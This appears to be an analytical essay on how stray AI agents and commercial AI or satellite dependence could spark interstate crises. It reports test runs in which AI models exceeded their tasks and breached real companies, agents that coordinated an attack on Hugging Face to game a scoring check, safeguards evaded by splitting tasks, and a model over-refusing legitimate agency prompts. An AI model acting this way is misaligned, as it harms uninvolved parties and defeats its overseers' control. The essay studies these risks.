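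Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in July the company searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins by Claude. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left them connected to the internet, although Claude had been told that it had no access. The earliest break-in dated from April, and neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

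The four models broke into real systems in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its invented target, downloaded user records and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, where 15 outside systems ran it. One of them leaked a security firm's login details, which the model used to enter the firm's database. An unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down, and broke into unrelated systems while looking for it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to end the test, but the command did not work. It then took over a stranger's computer.

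Anthropic at first described the July cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed recklessness and motivated reasoning, which here means reading the evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. To test for motivated reasoning, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 what the model had seen during its break-in, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in about 1 per cent of its steps.

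The evidence for recklessness comes from replaying the incident with changes. When the researchers made it more obvious that the systems were real, Mythos 5 wrote more often that they might be real, but it attacked about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan only when told outright that it had reached the public internet. The research model had stopped on its own when it recognised a real company, but in replays from that moment it stopped within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the test.

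OpenAI's case was much larger. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents stuck on a very hard hacking test got onto the internet and exchanged notes on an improvised message board. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated independently, found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026). At one point an agent noted that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

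An OpenAI team saw some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling a later outage did not know what that access meant. The company's alarm went off on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

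Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service during a test run by Irregular, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during testing by Irregular, but the public didn't learn of it until September. Google said the model stopped each time it identified the company as real, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

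### From a break-in to a crisis

For an incident like these to set two states against each other, five things would have to happen:

1. An agent exceeds its task and enters a network that nobody told it to attack.
2. The network belongs to a foreign armed force or runs something critical, such as a power grid.
3. The intrusion looks like preparation for an attack.
4. The victim blames a rival state.
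5. The victim responds before anyone has explained the error.

If all five happened, the agent would be an unintended actor.

There is now good evidence that agents exceed their tasks, at least in tests. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The company has not said how many runs had internet access, and the rate among those that did could be much higher. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to hack and the filters are on. But a military cyber unit would want its agents to hack with the filters off, so its operations would resemble the tests more than ordinary use.

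None of the developers has reported an agent entering a military network without orders. But the research model scanned about 9,000 targets, and Mythos 5's software could have run on any computer that downloaded it, so neither model selected its targets carefully. Agents can also break into government systems when someone directs them to. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) mentions an autonomous hack of Thailand's finance ministry and classes it as deliberate misuse.

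Some of the agents' behaviour would have looked like preparation for an attack. The early version of Opus 4.6 collected passwords and changed a computer's settings so that it would be easier to enter again, as an intruder might do before sabotaging it. OpenAI's agents spread through several groups of Hugging Face's servers over a weekend. But Hugging Face did not publicly blame a state, and no government had to decide how to respond.

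The 1998 case known as Solar Sunrise shows how officials might react. In February of that year, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq over weapons inspections, intruders broke into a series of American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and senior officials suspected Iraq. The intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who was coaching them. The case is good evidence that people who already expect an attack can mistake an aimless intrusion for a hostile state's work. It also counts against the claim that such a mistake leads to retaliation, because Washington did not retaliate in the weeks before investigators found the culprits.

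Governments have usually answered cyberattacks slowly, with criminal charges or sanctions. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. No state is known to have used force over an intrusion that later proved accidental.

Invented numbers can show how much depends on the setting. Suppose that 1 stray intrusion in 50 reaches a critical foreign network. In calm times 1 in 5 of those looks like preparation for an attack, the victim blames a state in 1 of 4 of the remaining cases, and it responds too early in 1 of 20 of those. The chance that a stray intrusion leads to a mistaken response is then

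1/50 × 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/20 = 1/20,000

In a crisis, the last three chances would rise together because they depend on the same fear. If they rose to 1 in 2, 1 in 2 and 1 in 5, the overall chance that a stray intrusion led to a mistaken response would be 1 in 1,000. Ten such intrusions during the crisis would carry about a 1 per cent risk of a mistaken response, and a thousand about 63 per cent. The number of agents may therefore matter as much as how well each one behaves.

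### Finding the culprit and the purpose

Attribution, or working out who is behind an intrusion, starts with the traces left on the victim's computers. Investigators compare the source of the traffic and the intruder's tools and working hours with those seen in earlier intrusions by known groups. Intelligence agencies may add intercepted messages or an informant's report. Political leaders then decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accuse anyone. Hackers can plant false clues, as Russian military hackers did when they disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics with software made to look North Korean.

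AI agents make some clues about who is behind an attack less useful. They can work at any hour and write new tools for each job. Happe and colleagues add that an agent's choices are partly random and hard to explain even afterwards. A model's country of origin doesn't reveal its user's nationality either. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that American models attacked an American company in the Hugging Face incident, and the company turned to a Chinese model for its defence.

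AI can also help the victim investigate a break-in. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI tools to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It learned what the intruder had done and suspected, correctly, that the intruder's software came from security research. But it did not know which model was responsible or who was running it until OpenAI came forward, more than a week after the break-in began.

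Intent is harder to establish than origin because it concerns what the intruder meant to do next. Someone who has stolen a password can use it to read files or to shut down a power station, and the theft looks the same either way. Telemetry, the activity data that computers record, "reveals behavior, not intent," according to the security company Trend Micro.

In the Hugging Face incident, most of the agents had already got the right answer to their test by cheating. They had read online that the scoring also checked whether a solution used the intended method, so they kept breaking into systems to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Outsiders would not have guessed this motive, and a defence ministry could reasonably disbelieve it if a rival offered it as an explanation during a crisis.

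An honest explanation may also change. Anthropic at first blamed mainly the test's set-up, and about a month later it blamed its models' reasoning as well. India similarly first blamed a malfunction for its stray missile and later blamed the crew. A rival could take such a correction as proof that the first account was a lie, even if the two governments had a channel for explaining incidents.

### When a state uses the same model on purpose

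In 2025 hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 targets around the world. OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack*, which summarises Anthropic's disclosure, says the model carried out most of the work. The hackers got past its safeguards by splitting the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless.

In that campaign, Claude did only what its users wanted, although they had disguised the purpose. People had chosen the victims, so Claude was not an unintended actor, and a government that blamed the state behind the operation would have been right. In the 2026 tests, nobody had chosen the real victims. Anyone who can read the model's instructions can see this difference, but a victim normally sees only what happened on its own computers.

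Deliberate campaigns also make it harder to believe that an intrusion was accidental. Google has found a North Korean military group using AI to test thousands of ways of attacking software, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). Suppose 99 of every 100 AI-run intrusions into defence ministries are deliberate. A ministry that treats them all as hostile will be right 99 times, and its own records may not help it recognise the accidental one.

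### Automatic retaliation

An automatic defence does little harm while it stays inside the defender's own network. For example, the public site where Mythos 5 published its malicious software automatically removed the software within about an hour. Fast defence is valuable because attacks can also be fast. Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI's agents had done in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks.

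Hack-back is more dangerous because the computers it disables may not belong to the attacker. OpenAI's agents took over an application that a customer was running on another company's cloud service and used it as a base. A program that struck back at that base would have hit the customer. If the customer had been a hospital or ministry in a third country, the defender would have started a new dispute with a state that had no part in the attack.

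Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, said in 2014 that the agency was developing a program that could strike back automatically. He objected because attackers route their traffic through innocent countries. It is not publicly known whether any state now relies on such a program.

A stray agent might also respond badly to being attacked. Mythos 5 mistook real security scanners that ran its software for scripted parts of the exercise. A similar agent could treat retaliation as a harder stage of its test and look for a way around it, which the defender would see as further aggression. As with the armed drone patrols, each side's software would react to the other's before anyone understood the first mistake. The remedy is fairly simple in principle. Software could block and isolate an intruder at once, but a person would have to approve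 anything that reaches outside the defender's network.

### Who answers for a stray agent

Under rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for what its own organs do, even when an official exceeds instructions. If an army's AI agent broke into a foreign network, the government could hardly escape responsibility by saying that nobody had ordered the intrusion. No international court has yet applied the rule to an AI agent, but judges would probably treat the agent as a tool of the unit that ran it. The victim would still have to show that the intrusion broke an international obligation, and governments disagree about whether entering a network without damaging it does.

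States are not normally responsible for what private companies do. The main exceptions are when a company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and when the state later adopts the company's conduct as its own. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Brazilian company, the United States would not have been responsible merely because OpenAI is American. A military contract would not necessarily change this. In a 1986 case about Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice asked whether the state had effective control of the specific operation that caused the harm, and nobody has effective control of an agent that is acting outside its instructions.

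A government can also be at fault for failing to prevent harm. The same court held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. Governments dispute how far this duty extends to cyberspace, and they can hardly know about an intrusion that the company itself has missed. But claims of ignorance will become less convincing as warnings accumulate. In a letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and warned that a future model could compromise critical infrastructure.

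The victim state faces legal limits too. It may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and stealing passwords or copying files falls far short of one. For lesser wrongs it may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps short of force meant to make the responsible state comply with the law. A government that takes them against the wrong state breaks the law, even if it made the mistake honestly. An automatic hack-back program would take that risk every time it struck back.

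The law of war has a similar gap for individuals. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and one test of direct participation is whether their act causes harm in a single step. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, argue that this test fails for a volunteer hacker who gives an autonomous system a broad goal and leaves it to run unsupervised, because the system then makes the harmful choices. To classify such cases, lawyers would need to know how much the person had decided at the start, and Saito and colleagues found that existing technical instruments for governing AI do not record this. Such a record would also help a government prove that its agent had acted outside its instructions.

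## Dependence on private AI, satellites and data centres

If a force depends on a system, that system can change the course of a crisis by stopping as well as by acting. Armed forces now rent much of their software, satellite communications and computing power from private companies. Generous, Cook and Pruet, who work with the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that the United States can barely use the most powerful AI models for many important defence tasks, so it needs closer partnerships with the companies that make them. Closer partnerships would also leave commanders more exposed to those companies' decisions and breakdowns.

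### Starlink over Crimea and Kherson

The best-known precedents involve satellites rather than AI. Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, connected Ukrainian troops and drones after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. That September, Ukraine sent explosive naval drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but the drones lost their connection. A year later, Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk reported that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast.

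Musk replied that "SpaceX did not deactivate anything," according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. He said the region had never had coverage and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson then withdrew the claim. In the correction quoted by Fortune (2023), Isaacson admitted he had wrongly thought that Musk first decided the policy on the night of the attack. The Washington Post, which had printed an extract from the book, also issued a correction, stating that Musk "had already disabled" coverage within 100 kilometres of the coast before the attack began, as reproduced by The Daily Wire.

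According to the corrections, nobody cut off coverage during the raid, but it is unclear from them whether the area had ever had it. Euromaidan Press' *UP* reports that witnesses interviewed by the news site Ukrainska Pravda say Musk did switch Starlink off during the attack. Most likely, coverage was already missing, the Ukrainians didn't know, and Musk refused to provide it. But Isaacson's correction relies on what Musk said later, so it is not independent evidence.

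Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation". Snopes (2023) reported that Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, answered that civilians and children were being killed because the service was unavailable. Ukraine attacked the fleet at Sevastopol anyway on 29 October 2022, with aerial and naval drones. Russia suspended its participation in a grain export agreement for a few days but did not respond with nuclear weapons. That counts against Musk's fears, although one outcome can't show how large the risk was in September.

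A stronger claim about the same autumn is that Musk actually shut off coverage. Three people told Reuters that he had ordered a senior engineer to cut it around Beryslav, in the Kherson region, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. Ukrainian troops were trying to surround Russian forces there. They lost communications and drone surveillance, and the encirclement failed, according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*, which gives Musk's motive as fear of nuclear escalation. SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it.

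If the three sources are right, the loss of service meets the definition of an unintended actor, because it changed an offensive over which Musk had no authority. It may have reduced the fighting near Beryslav, but it also left the Ukrainians unsure why they had lost service. Reuters (2025) reported that Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and received few explanations. A soldier whose terminal stops working can't tell whether the cause is a company's decision, a technical fault or Russian jamming.

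### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate and said that its terms of service prohibited mass surveillance of civilians (Microsoft, 2025). In September the company disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

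In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that investigators had read the company's own financial records and messages but never the customer's data. He also thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see. A military could fairly object that a supplier with such limited access cannot judge whether a particular intelligence operation is lawful or necessary. Microsoft maintained that it could still refuse to provide technology for a practice it banned everywhere. The Israeli military did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment.

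The decision probably had little military effect. The unit, known as Unit 8200, appears to have moved the recordings within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A protest group quoted by TechYes complained that the vast majority of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military was still in place. Microsoft also continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

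### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and Anthropic refused to drop its two limits.

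In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to power them. He offered to help improve their reliability and, if the Pentagon preferred another supplier, to keep Claude available during the switch. The next day, 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", then designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

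The war with Iran began a day after Trump's order. Claude was reportedly running inside Maven at the time, so the US military was at war while under orders to remove an AI system it was using. The government that gave the orders said it feared the company might withdraw the system without warning.

Whether Anthropic could have done so became a central question in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic supplies the Pentagon with Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security work. Once Anthropic delivers the finished model, it cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and its limits on use exist only in the contract. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone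 uses it. The government produced no evidence contradicting this account.

A federal appeals court ruled two to one in September that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges thought the lack of a remote "kill switch" did not settle the matter. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

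The judges' concern was reasonable, especially since Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their release, which leaves testers little time to notice a change. But every supplier trains its models, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms. The government conceded in the other case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had written the law to stop deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

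Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case for the designation, said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the military it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the limits. The district court described this as an offer to allow exceptions. Even so, an air-defence crew with a minute to decide would not have time to call. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He said these raised concern that the company might make its software stop working. He identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

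The dispute continues. In August the district court struck down one of the two designations and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals court upheld the other. Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but may use it elsewhere, according to MeriTalk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings before.

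### When the model itself refuses

The appeals court also feared that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court treated a decision by a company's staff and a refusal by its model as the same problem. Staff can enforce a contract only if they learn that a customer has broken it, and they may negotiate for weeks, whereas a model can refuse within seconds because of its training, without anyone at the company knowing.

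A small example occurred in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency. Presumably the requests, though legitimate for people who study dangerous diseases, resembled ones the model should refuse from the public. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or even careless. Military planners in a crisis might not have time for a fix like this.

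A model may also refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, raised this concern at the hearing, saying that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Signing Hegseth's clause would not have solved the problem, because changing a contract does not retrain a model. The Pentagon needs realistic tests to find out what a model will refuse, as well as firm supply terms to guard against a company's decisions.

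A refusal may sometimes prevent a disaster. A model that declined to plan an attack on a neutral ship could give its user a reason to reconsider, much as Arkhipov did for his captain in 1962. But Arkhipov could see the American ships signalling, whereas a model normally has only the information that its user and data sources provide. It may therefore refuse to help with a harmless exercise and help with a real attack that someone has described as an exercise.

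### The Iran-linked user

Anthropic has much more control over its commercial service. In September 2026 it announced that it had disrupted a user linked to Iran who was collecting information on American naval forces. Schuler reports that the user used Claude to help build software to identify and track naval positions from public sources. The material included ships' transponder identifiers, searches for commercial satellite images and information about American military personnel. The user also told Claude to look for weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and industrial control systems.

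When Anthropic stopped this work, a private company made a decision with a possible military effect, because better tracking could help Iran attack American ships. The intervention may only have caused a delay, because the user had already produced material, much of the information was public, and another model might be able to continue the work. Nobody has reported that the material led to an attack.

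Anthropic was supplying one side in a war and cutting off a user linked to the other, so Iran could hardly regard it as neutral, even if few Americans would want the company to have acted differently. The case also shows that a company's power to withdraw AI depends on where the model runs. Anthropic can monitor and close accounts on its own service, but it can't monitor or shut off a copy of Claude Gov inside the Pentagon's systems. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, and no company can recall those copies.

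### One fault, many users

A provider can also cause an outage by accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. A year later, a failure in Starlink's internal software took the network down worldwide for about two and a half hours. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces reported that Starlink had stopped working along the whole front.

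People who lose service may be unable to tell whether an attack caused it. Shortly before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's military used the network, but so did civilians in other countries, and the operators of thousands of German wind turbines lost their remote connection to them. Western governments later blamed Russia.

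Hidden dependence on one provider makes such losses easy to misread. Suppose a headquarters has three communications links, each of which fails by accident on 1 day in 100, and that in calm times an enemy attack would cut all three on 1 day in 10,000. If the accidental failures are independent, all three links will fail by accident on the same day about once in a million days. If the links secretly depend on the same provider, whose faults cause all these accidental failures, they will fail together on 1 day in 100.

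An officer who believes the links are independent will be about 99 per cent sure that a total loss means an attack. If the links share a provider, the real chance of an attack is about 1 per cent. A global outage is easier to recognise than a regional one, such as the reported shutdown near Beryslav, because civilians far from the war also lose service.

AI adds another kind of shared failure, in which the system keeps working but gives all its users the same wrong answer. If an update makes a model misidentify a certain type of ship, every headquarters that uses the model may report the same false threat. Someone could cause the same error deliberately by tampering with the model before delivery, so forces need ways to limit how far the effects of one compromised system spread.

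A political decision can have an equally wide effect. After Trump's order in February, the federal personnel office blocked Claude at once, and other agencies followed within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads, told its teams to pause work that used Claude. Users in these agencies knew why they had lost the model. A court suspended the order a month later.

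### Data centres and satellites as targets

The more an army depends on a commercial network, the more reason its enemy has to attack that network. *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), by James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, analyses the nuclear version of this danger, which comes from the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces.

Acton describes three ways in which a conventional attack on satellites, radars or communications that both kinds of force use could lead to nuclear war:

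- **Misinterpreted warning:** the victim takes the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike.
- **The damage-limitation window:** the victim fears losing its ability to reduce the harm from a nuclear war, for instance by intercepting missiles, and escalates while it still has that ability.
- **Crisis instability:** the victim fears that it will soon be unable to retaliate, and so comes under pressure to use its nuclear weapons first.

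Military use of commercial infrastructure can put its civilian users at risk. One data centre may serve a bank, a hospital and an army, and the bank may not know that it shares the building with the army. Under the law of war, the data centre becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. An attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians.

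In March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The damage disrupted banking and other online services. Iran's Fars news agency linked the Bahrain attack to the support it said such centres gave enemy forces. This suggests that the attack was deliberate, but a claim by an agency close to Iran's armed forces is not proof, and Iranian weapons were hitting many kinds of site in the Gulf. It is not publicly known whether the damaged centres were being used for military work.

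Nuclear powers have already threatened each other over private satellites. In October 2022 a Russian diplomat told a United Nations committee that "quasi-civilian" satellites used to help Ukraine could become legitimate targets for retaliation. The White House promised to respond to any attack on American infrastructure. An attack on a private company's satellites could therefore have brought the United States into direct conflict with Russia.

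A data centre would become much more dangerous to attack if it supported nuclear forces. An enemy can't tell from outside whose programs are running on which computers. If one of those programs analysed missile warnings, a strike meant to slow an army's targeting software could set off any of Acton's three mechanisms. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review warned that even a non-nuclear attack on warning or nuclear command systems might bring a nuclear response. It is not publicly known how far any nuclear power relies on commercial data centres for such work.

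### A brake on escalation or a private veto

Critics of the limits companies place on military use of their products argue that these limits give businesses power over wars without accountability for the result. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, told the institute that a supplier cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Musk's decisions in 2022 are the best evidence for this view. He had to guess how Russia would react, and Ukrainian soldiers could not vote him out or appeal his decisions.

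The case for limits is that a supplier may understand its product's weaknesses better than its customer does. Anthropic's warning that its models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons was a judgement about engineering as well as ethics. If Anthropic is right, its refusal could prevent mistaken shootdowns, which have happened even with older and simpler machines. The ban on mass surveillance of Americans protects civil liberties and has little to do with escalation between states.

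How and when a company imposes a limit matters a great deal for crisis stability. If commanders know in advance that they can't use a model in autonomous weapons, they can plan around it. But a company that suddenly cuts off access during an offensive leaves them no time to plan, which can be dangerous even if the company is trying to prevent escalation.

A company's limits also do little to restrain a customer that can switch to another supplier. Unit 8200 had another cloud company in mind, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Companies can also loosen their own limits. Erskine and Miller note that OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, though it kept one on weapons, and that Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Musk's refusal had more effect because Ukraine had no comparable network.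 A company's limits are therefore most effective where it has few rivals, but its unaccountable power is also greatest there.

Anthropic's power in the United States falls short of a veto. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without its limits, and the Pentagon eventually excluded the company and turned to its competitors. Foreign customers have much less power over American companies. When Ukraine needed Starlink coverage near Sevastopol, it could only ask Musk for it.

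## Safeguards inside an armed force

An armed force decides how its people use software and how much they check the output before acting on it, whatever limits the supplier sets. Governments usually promise that a human will stay in control, but this promise can mean several things.

### In, on and out of the loop

The Patriot missile system's semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop, meaning an operator must approve before it fires. Its automatic mode has a human on the loop, who can only stop it. When a human is out of the loop, nobody is in a position to stop the machine. One drone can work in all three ways on the same flight. It may need approval for its first shot, then fire unless the operator objects within ten seconds, then lose its radio link and continue without an operator.

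These terms describe control over one action, not over everything that led to it. People made every decision leading to the boarding of the Chinese ship, but the planners apparently did not know that the reason for the operation came from a chatbot.

The main American rules, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), use different terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which is roughly a human in the loop. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is one that its operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage, roughly a human on the loop. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. The weapon may still find targets, rank them and time the shot, so the operator may be choosing from a list that software compiled.

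### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 American government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level that suits every case. This flexibility makes sense because a crew facing a salvo of missiles needs a different arrangement from a staff choosing buildings to bomb. But nobody could tell from the phrase alone whether one minute was enough for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American wording with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which are just as flexible.

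The directive is more exact about approval. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, although two of the worst mistakes with air-defence systems, over Iraq and the Strait of Hormuz, happened in that role. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, which is most likely in a crisis.

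The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, such as AI agents that break into networks, or to systems that are not weapons, such as chatbots that misread cargo manifests. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring much more decision-support software under review, though reviewers would have far more programs to examine.

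The wording of the 2023 directive may already have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. Five days later, a Senate committee finished a draft defence bill that would write parts of the 2023 directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase about appropriate human judgment but adds details, such as a way for operators to end an engagement and take manual control. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put robust guardrails in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

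### When approval is a real check

If a program recommends 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors lets 10 through, while one who catches 10 per cent lets 45 through. Having a human in the loop therefore does not guarantee that most errors are caught. An armed force could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by inserting false targets into exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject, much as airports test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into luggage scans.

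Reviewers first need enough time to check a warning. In a scenario from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an AI system warns that Russian tanks are entering the Suwalki Gap, the strip of Polish and Lithuanian land that connects the Baltic states to the rest of NATO. The system lists several responses, and the commander has minutes to choose. Checking what the tanks are doing would take longer, so the commander's approval may become a formality.

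People checking an AI system's output also need information from outside that system. The same program produces both a label and its confidence score, so a high score does not independently confirm the label. Radioing a neighbouring unit or looking at the original image can reveal an error that affects both.

Operators need to know where a system is likely to fail, as well as its average accuracy. A program that is right 98 per cent of the time could still be wrong half the time about descending aircraft with faulty transponders, if such aircraft are rare. An operator who knows this will be more suspicious of its judgments about those aircraft. Operators also need to know what the system will do next, as the second Patriot shootdown of 2003 showed, and the directive requires a display that makes this clear.

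Finally, reviewers must be able to refuse without ruining their careers. Imagine an officer who expects a penalty of 10 for rejecting a real target but only 2 for approving a false one, because the machine recommended it. If p is the chance that the target is false, refusing is the safer choice for the officer only when

2 × p > 10 × (1 − p)

or when p is above 83 per cent. With equal penalties, the officer would refuse at anything above 50 per cent. Training in automation bias would not change this calculation, but fairer inquiries and promotion boards could.

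Critics suspect that the person who approves is there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Keating adds that as systems become more automated, total errors fall but people account for a larger share of the rest, so an inquiry will often find a human to blame. The Senate draft would require commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. That is fair to an operator who had the time and information to catch the error. If the operator had neither, the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the procedure or put it into service.

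### Thirty minutes of warning

A nuclear warning leaves the least time for approval. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. NORAD's own assessment of the false alarm in November 1979 took eight. Assume that satellites need two minutes to detect and track the launch, that staff need three to reach the leader, and that crews need ten to receive an order, authenticate it and launch. The leader then has

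30 − 2 − 8 − 3 − 10 = 7 minutes

to hear a briefing and decide. The three assumed figures could each be wrong by several minutes, but a leader would hardly have time to investigate the warning under any plausible set. The warning centre makes the real check during its eight minutes, and the leader depends on how well it did so. Missiles from submarines allow even less time. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that Soviet submarines off the American coast could destroy the White House within six or eight minutes, which is no longer than NORAD's assessment took.

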